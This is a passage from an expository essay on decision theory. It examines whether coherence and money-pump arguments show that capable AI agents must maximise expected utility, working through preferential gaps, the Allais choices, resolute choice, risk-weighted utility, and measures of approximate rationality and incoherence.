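which here is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Suppose instead that 80% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and that treatment 1 still cured all of those and treatment 0 half. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 80% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 60%, so the system would have to choose treatment 1. With these cure rates, we can predict the choice once more than two-thirds of patients have healthy blood pressure without the drug. The bound is exact, in that whenever it isn't positive, some model that fits all the observations makes treatment 1 no better than treatment 0.

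Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions one at a time. If the system's beliefs may differ from the observed frequencies by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55, and that of treatment 0 from −0.8 to −0.88. If the system only approximately maximises expected utility, so that it may overlook differences smaller than some threshold, we can predict its choice only when the guaranteed advantage exceeds that threshold. In the case with 80% healthy patients the guaranteed advantage is 0.2, so we couldn't predict the choice of a system that overlooks differences of up to 0.25.

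The system may also have learned to pursue something other than recovery. If it meets its own measure of success in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, the two bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how its measure relates to recovery, both bounds are −1, which is uninformative. The same happens if the system learns that part of its environment has changed but nobody specifies how. The bounds tighten if we have observed the system in several environments, provided its beliefs were accurate in each.

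### What a utility description has to specify

Suppose we know only that a delivery robot maximises expected utility. To predict its route when a corridor closes, we also need to know what its utility depends on. This could be the number of parcels delivered by the end of the day, the distance it travels, or its own movements. We also need to know which differences its utility ignores, for example whether a parcel left at the back door counts as delivered.

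The robot's behaviour also depends on its beliefs. If it wants to deliver parcels, it will wait at the closed door if it expects someone to open it, and otherwise go round. We need either evidence of what it believes about the other corridors or a reason to think its training gave it an accurate map. We also need to know how large its mistakes might be, since a robot that loses up to a minute on most trips may take any route within a minute of the fastest.

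We have to settle all this before the robot moves, or at least make the description simple enough that we haven't just fitted it to past journeys. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply any of these details. Once we have them, we can say which routes would show that the description is wrong.

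## The objection that an agent can break the axioms and still avoid sure losses

The coherence argument assumes that an agent whose preferences break any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will follow a dominated strategy in some possible situation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem establishes this. Money pumps work against agents with cyclic preferences, but he thinks an agent can break Completeness without ever accepting a sure loss. Some decision theorists had already objected to Independence on the grounds that a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes.

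Both objections concern utility over outcomes, such as owning a painting or winning a sum of money, and not over whole histories.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate this and still choose whenever it has to, because it can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and if we add a dollar to either pot, she prefers that one. In Thornley's other example, a woman chooses between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She may have no preference, and still have none when we add a dollar to the egg. She then has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

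We can distinguish indifference from a gap in an agent's preferences by slightly improving or worsening one of the options. An indifferent agent will have a preference after any such change, while an agent with a gap will still lack one after some of them. If the woman tosses a coin between the egg and the album, that doesn't show she is indifferent, because she might also toss a coin between the album and the egg with a dollar added.

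No single utility function fits a gap. The woman prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility. She has no preference between the album and either of these, so if no preference meant equal utility, the album would need to have two different utilities at once. But a set of utility functions can describe her. Suppose one function gives the egg 100 and the album 90, another gives the egg 100 and the album 110, and both value a dollar at 0.01. She prefers one thing to another only when both functions rank it higher.

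Preferences involving lotteries can also have gaps. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes Robert Aumann's example of someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof requires an exact probability of coffee at which her preference flips, but there may be only a range in which she has no preference.

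Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that standard decision theory gives no advice to people who have them. It also wouldn't be hard to build a machine with incomplete preferences. A program could score each option for speed and safety, and prefer one option to another only if the first scored higher on both.

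### A pump for Completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump for Completeness in 1997. The woman owns the egg, and a dealer offers her the album for it. If she accepts, he offers the egg back for the album and $1. She has no preference at either step, so she might accept both offers. She would then have the egg and be $1 poorer, although she knew both offers in advance and could have refused them.

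She can refuse either offer without acting against a preference, so this pump, unlike the one for cyclic preferences, doesn't force her to lose anything. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that it is a poor way to make money. If she keeps the album, the dealer has only exchanged it for the egg.

Thornley proposes a policy that blocks the money pump, which is to never choose an option strictly worse than one already turned down. Once the woman has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus $1, so she keeps the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus $1, so following the policy here doesn't go against her preferences.

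He also offers a proof that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent can take X now, or move on and choose between Y and Z. If Y and Z are both worse than X, the agent can foresee this and takes X. Now suppose it moves on and prefers Y to Z. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by excluding Y, and it excludes Y only if Y is worse than X. But Z is worse than Y, so Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have moved on. The same reasoning covers longer series of offers.

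The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Thornley defends the last two assumptions by saying that if an agent lacks this knowledge or foresight, we can blame its losses on that rather than on the gaps in its preferences. This is a fair answer to whether gaps are a defect, but it's less helpful for predicting which machines people will build, because a machine that trades without knowing what comes next still incurs the losses.

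Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the idea into a set of theorems. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets the agent follow any plan still open to it that is not worse than another open plan or than a plan that was available earlier.

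Petersen proves that an agent with gaps is opportunistic if it follows this rule. The result holds for an agent that picks a plan at each step without asking whether it will keep to it, but when outcomes are uncertain, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition isn't needed if the agent reasons backwards. Petersen also weakens Thornley's assumption about transitivity, requiring only that the agent has no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next.

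### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson describes a money pump that does force an agent with gaps in its preferences to pay, if the agent accepts his assumptions. The woman again starts with the egg, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping if she accepts one.

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

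If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for nothing. But she has no preference between the egg and the album minus $1, so she might accept the fourth offer and end up with the album minus $1. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with something worse than the album, and can't get her anything she prefers to it, so a cautious person would take the album. This means that at the second offer she is in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg minus $2, and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she accepts and pays $1 for an egg she already owned.

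Thornley's policy removes the risk. After refusing the album, she won't accept the album minus $1, and after refusing the egg minus $1, she won't accept the egg minus $2. If she can rely on this, she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson would not let her rely on it. He assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. By the fourth offer, the woman can no longer take the album for nothing, so her earlier refusal is a sunk cost. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this treatment of agents. Strictly speaking, Gustafsson's agent can remember what it refused, but it is not allowed to let the memory affect what it does.

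His principle has some appeal as an account of rationality, since we usually tell people to ignore sunk costs, but that gives little reason to expect a capable machine to follow it. A machine can easily store a list of what it has turned down and use the list to break ties without giving up anything it cares about. Thornley's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that gaps lead to losses when the agent knows what is coming.

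### Committees and contracts

An agent could also deal with a gap in its preferences by keeping whatever it already has. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change. If one of two members cares about pepperoni on a pizza and the other about mushrooms, the committee won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. If the number of options is finite, any preferences without a cycle can be represented by some committee of this kind.

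Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders may compete so hard that nobody can exploit the market as a whole. But the market need not have a utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is divided among the traders. The traders won't voluntarily redistribute their wealth, so the market doesn't rank one distribution against another.

A committee like this is safe from Chang's pump because it never trades the egg for the album, but it can miss gains. Suppose the dealer will offer the album for the egg, and then the egg plus $1 for the album. The committee refuses the first trade and keeps the egg, when accepting both trades would have left it with the egg and $1.

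This weakness led Wentworth to change his mind. He credits the AI researcher Nate Soares, who wrote up their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of a committee can do better by signing a contract, which turns the committee into a maximiser.

In one example, John and David share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Each step up a ranking is worth one unit. They receive random offers to replace their pizza, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John therefore refuses to replace mushroom with anchovy, and David refuses to replace anchovy with pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

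Suppose that over 100 evenings, the last offer is to replace mushroom with anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy with pepperoni on 40. Without a contract, they refuse all 60 offers. Under a contract, John agrees always to allow the first exchange, and David agrees to allow the second if a coin lands heads. On average, they will then eat anchovy as often as before, pepperoni on 20 more evenings and mushroom on 20 fewer. Each of them expects to gain 20 units.

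Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a preference gap between C and each of them. By adding preferences at random in the right proportions, the agent can get B more often and A less often without changing how often it gets C. If no such trio exists, the options fall into ranked groups with no preferences inside a group, so a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that an agent with real gaps has a reason to rewrite its preferences until the gaps are gone.

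They acknowledge several weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they need to agree on how likely each offer is. An agent that will never receive one of the offers gains nothing from a contract about it.

Thornley answers in the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?* that the gain comes from the committee's decision rule, not from the gaps in its preferences. He suggests the Caprice Rule, under which an agent avoids a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on every utility function in its set and better on at least one. It may choose freely among the rest. If the committee holds mushroom and knows that both offers are coming, this rule has it accept anchovy to get pepperoni, without a contract. The contract argument therefore works against an agent that always keeps what it has, but not against one that knows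 the offers and plans ahead.

### Offers that may not come

Wentworth's reply is that agents seldom know which trades will be available, even if they think ahead. Suppose the woman can swap the egg for the album, and there is then a 50% chance that the dealer will offer the egg plus $1 for the album. She has three simple policies:

- keep the egg
- swap it, and swap back if she can (giving an even chance of the egg plus $1 or the album)
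- swap it, and keep the album whatever happens

One critic thinks the second policy dominates the first. It leaves her a dollar better off if the dealer makes his second offer, and otherwise leaves her with the album, which is no worse than the egg. Thornley disagrees, because dominance requires the album to be at least as good as the egg, and it isn't. She can't compare the two, so she may reasonably prefer neither policy.

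He adds that the critic's standard would itself produce cyclic preferences. We can check this with a die that decides between three prizes:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Egg plus $1 | Album | Egg |
| Lottery 2 | Egg | Egg plus $1 | Album |
| Lottery 3 | Album | Egg | Egg plus $1 |

If the die shows 1 or 2, the first lottery's prize is a dollar better than the second's, and otherwise she has no preference between the two prizes. By the critic's standard, she must therefore prefer the first lottery to the second. For the same reason, she must prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, although all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. She would then be open to the ordinary money pump. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) addresses the related question of when the chances of good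 outcomes alone should make an agent with incomplete preferences prefer one gamble to another.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument still has some force here. Suppose the woman tosses a coin to decide between keeping the egg and taking the album for good, which gives her an even chance of each. If she instead always swapped, and swapped back when she could, she would have an even chance of the egg plus $1 or the album. The coin toss is worse than this on every utility function in her set, although neither keeping the egg nor taking the album for good is worse on all of them.

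So choosing at random between permissible plans can waste something that no single plan wastes. She can avoid the waste without closing the gap in her preferences if she applies Thornley's rule to policies that include their coin tosses. For example, she may still keep the egg. But following the rule then takes much more than breaking an occasional tie, and it is unclear whether an agent with gaps that follows it still comes close to a maximiser.

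### Whether the policy completes the preferences

Several critics suspect that an agent which avoids all these losses has in effect completed its preferences. The Caprice Rule makes later choices depend on earlier ones, so each arbitrary choice could act as a new preference. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth says that Petersen's agent seems to pick a plan at the start and then behave as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

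Petersen replies with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict that it will drink. This doesn't show that it preferred water, because if we put it back at the start, it might go to the hay.

He also considers agents that discover new options over time. Such an agent may have to rule out more and more options because it has turned down better ones. Suppose it ranks books against each other and records against each other but can't compare a book with a record. After passing up a good book, it will refuse worse ones, but it may still choose either the best book or the best record. In general, if the options fall into several classes that the agent can't compare with each other, it can always choose arbitrarily between at least one option from each class. If no new options appear, it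 keeps all its freedom to choose between options it can't compare.

The two sides partly disagree about which behaviour would show that an agent breaks the axioms. Thornley gives the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades back, and then refuses to trade A for a slightly better version of B. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would accept the better B. A critic answers that an agent that prefers A to both versions of B could make the same trades, since it need not take the shortest route to A. The critic is right about a single run. But suppose we could restart the agent many times, and it sometimes chose A and sometimes B, both before and after we improved B. Then no utility function over A and B would fit its choices.

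A utility function over histories would still fit the agent's behaviour, but such a function can fit any behaviour, so this reply to Thornley succeeds only by making the claim empty. An agent maximising a utility function over outcomes would prefer the improved B, but the agent with a gap in its preferences doesn't.

### What counts as a coherence theorem

Some of Thornley's readers object that his title depends on an unusually narrow definition of "coherence theorem". He uses the term for a theorem that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky used it more loosely, for any result that an agent must be consistent in some respect if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Many theorems meet that looser definition.

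The complaint about the title is reasonable. One reader gave a short proof that an agent has no cyclic preferences if it states a price for every switch between two situations and nobody can money-pump it. That is surely a coherence theorem in the ordinary sense, but it rules out only cycles, and the argument about AI depends on all four axioms. Thornley replies that, however we define "coherence theorem", either there are none or the ones that exist don't support the argument.

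His survey of the usual candidates supports this. The representation theorems aren't about losses, Dutch book arguments concern only degrees of belief, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. In his 2007 paper, Omohundro claims to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, but he overlooks Completeness. Much of the argument survives if we assume that preferences are complete and transitive, but we then have to defend that assumption on other grounds, because the theorems don't justify it.

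Gaps affect the other axioms as well, because Gustafsson's pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness.

### The Allais choices over time

Suppose now that an agent has complete and transitive preferences but breaks Independence, as many people do in the choices that Allais devised. A common version uses 100 numbered tickets, one of which the agent draws at random:

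| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. The options in each pair differ only on the first 11 tickets, so no utilities for the prizes fit both choices, as with the urn.

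To turn this into a loss, we can split the draw into two stages. A man first learns whether his ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, he gets nothing. If it is, he chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw he would like to take the gamble, because this amounts to option D. But suppose he knows that once he learns his ticket is one of the first 11, he will want the certain million. He then expects to get, in effect, option C.

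Someone now offers to lock in the gamble for $100. The man prefers option D minus $100 to option C, so he pays, though he could have had option D for nothing by waiting and taking the gamble. He pays because he looks ahead, whereas in Yudkowsky's example with the switch, only an agent that ignored the next offer lost money.

He might instead prefer to gamble once he is down to 11 tickets. Then we change the prize for the other 89 tickets to $1 million, so that the two plans amount to options A and B. Before the draw he wants A, but he foresees that he will gamble and end up with B, so he pays to lock in the certain million. Anyone who makes the Allais choices, looks ahead, and has a preference at the second stage will therefore pay in one version or the other.

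### Resolute choice and updateless policies

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way of acting over time, called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out. In the first version, the man decides to take the gamble if he gets the chance. When his ticket turns out to be one of the first 11, he takes the gamble as planned, so he gets option D without paying the $100.

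AI researchers discuss a similar idea called updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best from its starting point, before it received its latest information. Petersen treats this as an informal version of resolute choice. Thornley prefers to keep the terms separate, because an agent can update its beliefs and still stick to a plan.

To be resolute, the man has to take the gamble at a moment when, if he faced the choice afresh, he would prefer the certain million. The woman with the egg didn't have to act against a preference, because she had none between the album and the egg minus $1, and her earlier choice only broke a tie. Resolute choice can also protect an agent with cyclic preferences from money pumps, but that agent must likewise act against what it would then prefer. Thornley's defence of gaps is therefore stronger than the corresponding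 defence of breaking Independence.

Still, the resolute man never pays for something he could have had for free, even though his choices don't fit expected utility. In each sequential problem he acts like a maximiser of some kind, but he follows plan A in one and plan D in the other, and no single utility function for the prizes allows both. A machine could behave the same way if it could commit itself to a plan, or if its designers chose its whole policy in advance.

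### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which the Allais choices are reasonable, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Besides probabilities and utilities, her agent has a function r, which describes how much it cares about its chances of doing better than the worst outcome. To evaluate a gamble, we list the outcomes from worst (x₁) to best, start with the utility of the worst, and add each improvement weighted by r:

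u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(x₃ or better)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

Say that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 100 and 200, and that r(p) = p². Option A is worth 100. Option B is worth

0.99² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = 98.01 + 1 = 99.01

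Option C is worth 0.11² × 100 = 1.21, and option D is worth 0.1² × 200 = 2. The agent chooses A and D, as many people do. With the same utilities, an expected-utility maximiser would choose B, which has an expected utility of 109.

This agent is vulnerable to the second version of the sequential problem. Once only 11 tickets remain, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 200, or about 165, so the agent prefers it to the certain million. But before the draw, it prefers A to B. If it looks ahead, it will pay any fee worth less than 0.99 units of utility to lock in A.

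Buchak's formula ranks gambles but doesn't specify how an agent should act over time. An agent that combines it with resolute choice sticks to A and pays nothing. An agent that uses foresight instead pays, and a defender can say that it is buying protection against its own later choice. Gustafsson answers this defence in the case of cyclic preferences. He agrees that paying is reasonable given the agent's preferences, and concludes that the preferences are at fault for putting it in that position.

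### What Gustafsson has to assume

To get from the fact that the agent pays to that conclusion, Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Against resolute agents, he also needs Decision-Tree Separability, which forbids the man from taking the gamble just because he planned to.

A resolute agent might reply that it isn't acting against its preferences, because it values a million dollars less if it gets the money by abandoning a plan than if it gets it by keeping to one. Gustafsson answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks it's irrational to care whether one could have had something else. Without a rule like this, any series of choices could satisfy the axioms.

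Thoma objects that Gustafsson's argument combines two standards. He judges a choice by the prospects still open to the agent when he uses backward induction, but by the prospects open at the beginning when he faults the agent for paying for something it could have had for free. These standards conflict for an agent that breaks Independence, so it must fail one of them at the second stage. Gustafsson replies that they never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser, and that an agent bound to fail one of them is irrational, which is what he set out to show. His reply works only if both standards are binding. A resolute agent accepts only the standard based on the prospects open at the beginning, and an agent that goes by its current prospects sees nothing wrong with having paid.

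He also assumes that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter how likely the agent is to meet a money pump. He says his argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful. That may be acceptable in a theory of rationality, but it doesn't help predict what machines will do.

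For Continuity, even Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. An agent might prefer $1 to nothing and nothing to death, but refuse every gamble that offers $1 with any chance of death, however small. It then gives up a dollar that it would almost certainly have received safely, but the loss is never certain, because refusing might have saved its life.

| Axiom | Argument from loss | Key assumption | Main reply |
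|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An agent with a gap may trade A for B and then B for a worse A; in Gustafsson's version it pays at the start | Options the agent has turned down must not affect its later choices | Thornley's policy avoids the loss and only breaks ties |
| Transitivity | An agent with cyclic preferences pays to keep what it already has | The agent acts on its current preference at every step | A resolute agent doesn't pay, but may have to act against a preference; the pump also covers only cycles |
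| Independence | An agent that makes the Allais choices pays to lock in a plan that it could have followed for free | The agent will choose after the draw as if the earlier plan didn't exist | A resolute or updateless agent follows the plan without paying, even if it ranks plans by Buchak's formula |
| Continuity | An agent gives up an almost certain gain to avoid a tiny risk | An almost certain loss counts against the agent in the same way as a sure one | The loss is never certain |

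## How close small violations leave an agent to expected-utility maximisation

Defenders of the coherence argument don't expect a real machine to satisfy the axioms exactly, so they say that a capable agent approximates an expected-utility maximiser. This could mean that the agent loses little as measured by the maximiser's utility function, that its preferences break the axioms only slightly, or that it mostly makes the same choices as a maximiser. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

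Suppose a purchasing program buys a box of paper every day from one of two shops. One charges £20.00 and the other £20.01, and the program always picks the more expensive one. In a year it wastes £3.65 out of about £7,300, but it never chooses the shop that a maximiser trying to save money would. If there are three shops and the program prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it violates Transitivity. It still loses almost no money as long as the prices stay within a penny of each other and nobody charges it for switching.

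Agreeing with a maximiser on most choices doesn't guarantee small losses either, since the one choice in a thousand on which the agent differs may be the important one. The level of agreement also depends on which choices we count. The medical system that Bellot and colleagues describe could make the same choices as a well-informed maximiser for every familiar patient and still choose differently once patients start taking a second drug.

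### Almost satisfying Independence

There is a theorem that connects small violations of Independence to small losses. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, start with two lotteries, p and q, between which an agent is indifferent. They mix p with a third lottery r, giving p a weight of α. Independence would require the agent to be equally happy with a mixture that gives q the same weight. Their relaxed axiom, ε-independence, requires only that there is some weight α′ within ε of α such that

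αp + (1 − α)r ~ α′q + (1 − α′)r

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a holiday for certain and a 60% chance of a car. Under exact Independence, it must also be indifferent between a 50% chance of the holiday and a 30% chance of the car. If ε is 0.02, the weight on the 60% chance can be anything from 0.48 to 0.52, so the matching chance of the car can be anything from 28.8% to 31.2%.

The theorem is that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy ε-independence, there are two functions, u and ℓ, that give every lottery a number from 0 to 1. The first reproduces the agent's preferences exactly, and the second is an expected-utility function. They agree on every certain prize, and on every lottery

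|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < n²ε

where n is the number of possible prizes.

Chambers and Echenique get a better bound from a similar axiom about lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. As in the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof, the value u(p) of a lottery p is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between p and a gamble that gives the best prize with that probability and the worst prize otherwise. The axiom requires the value of a mixture of two lotteries to be within ε of the weighted average of their values. We can build a lottery with k possible prizes in k − 1 steps, starting with one prize and mixing in another at each step. Each step introduces an error of less than ε, so the lottery's value differs from its expected utility by less than (k − 1)ε.

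With ten prizes and an ε of 0.01, the first bound is 1, which is the whole scale and so rules nothing out, while the second is 0.09.

Chambers and Echenique illustrate the idea with a variant of Allais's puzzle. People choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran an experiment with these numbers, most people chose the certain 3,000 first, but then the 20% chance of 4,000. Chambers and Echenique reproduce this pattern with prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities. In their version, raising the 25% chance to 27% is enough to reverse the second choice, so an adjustment of 0.02 reconciles these four lotteries with Independence.

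They point out that this covers only the four lotteries. The same model violates Independence more on other lotteries. In the model, $3,000 for certain is worth the same as about a 94% chance of $4,000. Independence would then make a 50% chance of $3,000 worth the same as about a 47% chance of $4,000, but in the model it is worth the same as about a 40% chance. To allow for this, ε has to be at least 0.07. With three prizes (nothing, $3,000 and $4,000), the first theorem then guarantees at best that the distance is below 0.63, although the actual distance at this lottery is only about 0.07. An agent may therefore be much closer to a maximiser than the theorem guarantees.

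Suppose u and ℓ never differ by more than 0.05. If one lottery's expected utility is more than 0.1 higher than another's, the agent must prefer it, because the two errors add up to at most 0.1. So the agent never loses more than 0.1 in a single choice, measured by ℓ. When two lotteries are closer than that, it may choose the worse one every time, as the purchasing program did. A small violation of Independence therefore limits the loss from each choice, but the agent's choices can still differ from those of an expected-utility maximiser.

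The best and worst prizes set the scale, so they determine whether 0.1 is a small loss. Suppose a warehouse robot's worst outcome is burning the building down, with a value of 0, and its best is finishing its work on time, with a value of 1. Finishing an hour late might be worth 0.999. A guarantee to within 0.1 then allows the robot to finish either on time or an hour late, and also to accept nearly a 10% chance of a fire where a maximiser would accept none. The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with the differences that matter to us.

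A further result covers prospects whose payments depend on an unknown state of the world. Suppose an agent's value for an even mixture of two prospects is always within $1 of the average of their values, however large the payments. Then some linear function is within $2 of the agent's valuation for every prospect. After rescaling, this function weights the payment in each state by a probability. If the agent's preferences also stay the same when we multiply every payment by the same number, the linear function fits exactly, because an error of even one cent would grow to $10 if we multiplied the payments by a thousand, which would break the $1 limit.

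In all these results, Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity hold exactly. They therefore don't apply to an agent with cyclic preferences or preferential gaps.

### Wasted budgets and distorted odds

Economists often measure violations from data on what people buy. Suppose apples cost £2 and oranges £1, and an agent buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. The next week the prices are swapped, and it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. Each week it spends £10, though it could have bought the other week's bundle for £8. No utility function fits both choices if the agent always wants more of something.

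The economist Sydney Afriat proposed what is usually called the critical cost efficiency index to measure how serious such a conflict is. We suppose that the agent could spend only a fraction of its budget on other bundles, and find the largest fraction at which its choices no longer conflict. At 80% of the budget, or £8, the agent could only just have afforded the bundle it turned down, so we no longer have to conclude that it wasted money. The index is therefore 0.8. An index of 1 means that some utility function fits all the purchases.

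That function need not be an expected-utility function. Suppose the agent buys tickets instead of apples and oranges. A heads ticket costs £2 and pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads, and a tails ticket costs £1 and pays £10 if it lands tails. The agent buys 4 heads tickets and 2 tails tickets. If this is its only purchase, no other purchase can conflict with it, so Afriat's index is 1. But the agent could have bought 2 heads tickets and 4 tails tickets for £8. It would have had the same chances of winning £40 and £20 and kept £2, so no expected-utility maximiser who wants money would make the purchase it made.

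Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure this second kind of failure. They ask how far the odds that the agent acts on would have to differ from the true odds for its purchases to fit expected utility. For each purchase and each pair of states, the ratio of the two must lie between

1/(1 + e) and 1 + e

and their measure is the smallest e for which a single risk-averse utility function then fits all the purchases. The agent with the tickets bought more of the kind that cost twice as much, so it must act as if heads were at least twice as likely as tails. The true odds are even, which makes e equal to 1. Echenique and colleagues prove that we get the same number if we suppose instead that the agent has the right odds but misreads the relative prices, or that its utility in each state varies from one purchase to the next.

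However, e doesn't measure how much the agent loses. Suppose it buys 501 heads tickets at £2 each and 499 tails tickets at £1 each. It could have swapped the two amounts and saved £2 out of £1,501, or about 0.13%, but e is still 1 because it bought more of the more expensive ticket. A very cautious maximiser would buy almost equal numbers of each, and the agent comes extremely close to that.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to 3,719 people in three earlier experiments. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. The median e in each experiment was between about 2.1 and 2.7, so fitting a typical person's choices required the odds to be wrong by a factor of more than three at some point. e varied as much among people with a perfect score on Afriat's index as in the whole group. People who did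 better on tests of cognitive ability had a lower e on average.

How far people appear to be from expected utility depends on which mistakes the analysis allows for, and these figures may overstate the distance. A single bad choice can determine e, because the limit has to hold for every purchase. Echenique and colleagues repeated the analysis without each person's worst one or two choices and found the same general patterns, including the link with demographic characteristics. They also devised a statistical test that allows for people misreading prices. The test rejected expected utility for at most 30% of people in any experiment, and for far fewer when they assumed larger misreadings.

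### Incoherent beliefs

An agent can also come close to having coherent probabilities. The agent in the Dutch book example priced a ticket on each of two candidates at 30 cents, and a ticket on either of them winning at 70 cents. Each winning ticket paid $1, and the agent was sure to lose 10 cents to a bookmaker who traded one of each. The size of that loss doesn't measure how incoherent the agent's prices are, because a bookmaker who traded ten of each would take $1 from the same agent.

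*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) solves this by dividing the sure loss by the amount at stake and taking the highest rate an opponent can achieve. The agent risks 70 cents on the ticket it buys and 70 cents on each of the two it sells, or $2.10 in all, so its rate of loss is 10/210, or about 4.8%. The bookmaker risks only 90 cents, so his rate of profit is about 11%. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) adds a neutral viewpoint. Dividing by the face value of the three tickets, for example, gives a rate of 3.3%.

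The choice of denominator could change which of two agents counts as more incoherent. The approach does answer one objection to Dutch books, that real traders don't buy and sell at the same price. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, define similar rates for agents that set separate buying and selling prices.

A low rate of loss benefits an agent if somebody is likely to exploit it. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel looked for a more general reason to get closer to coherence. They measure incoherence by the distance from an agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel showed that an incoherent agent can always adjust its probabilities towards coherence in a way that is certain to make them more accurate and also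 reduces its exposure to Dutch books.

We can check this on the agent with the three tickets. Its probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, and the nearest coherent ones are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. To measure inaccuracy, we take the difference between each probability and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), square it, and add up the squares. If the first candidate wins, the original probabilities score

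0.7² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.67

and the adjusted ones score about 0.667. The scores are the same if the second candidate wins or if neither does, so the agent becomes slightly more accurate whatever happens. If it goes only halfway, it still gains some accuracy, and its sure loss falls from 10 cents to 5.

But the agent could also become coherent by moving to 0.7, 0 and 0.7. If the second candidate then won, the agent's score would be 1.58, more than twice as bad as before. So an agent's beliefs can become more coherent without becoming more accurate. Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs a small amendment before it explains why less incoherence is better. Babic objects that this way of comparing two incoherent agents makes the verdict about which is more rational depend too much on luck.

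### Agents with limited computing power

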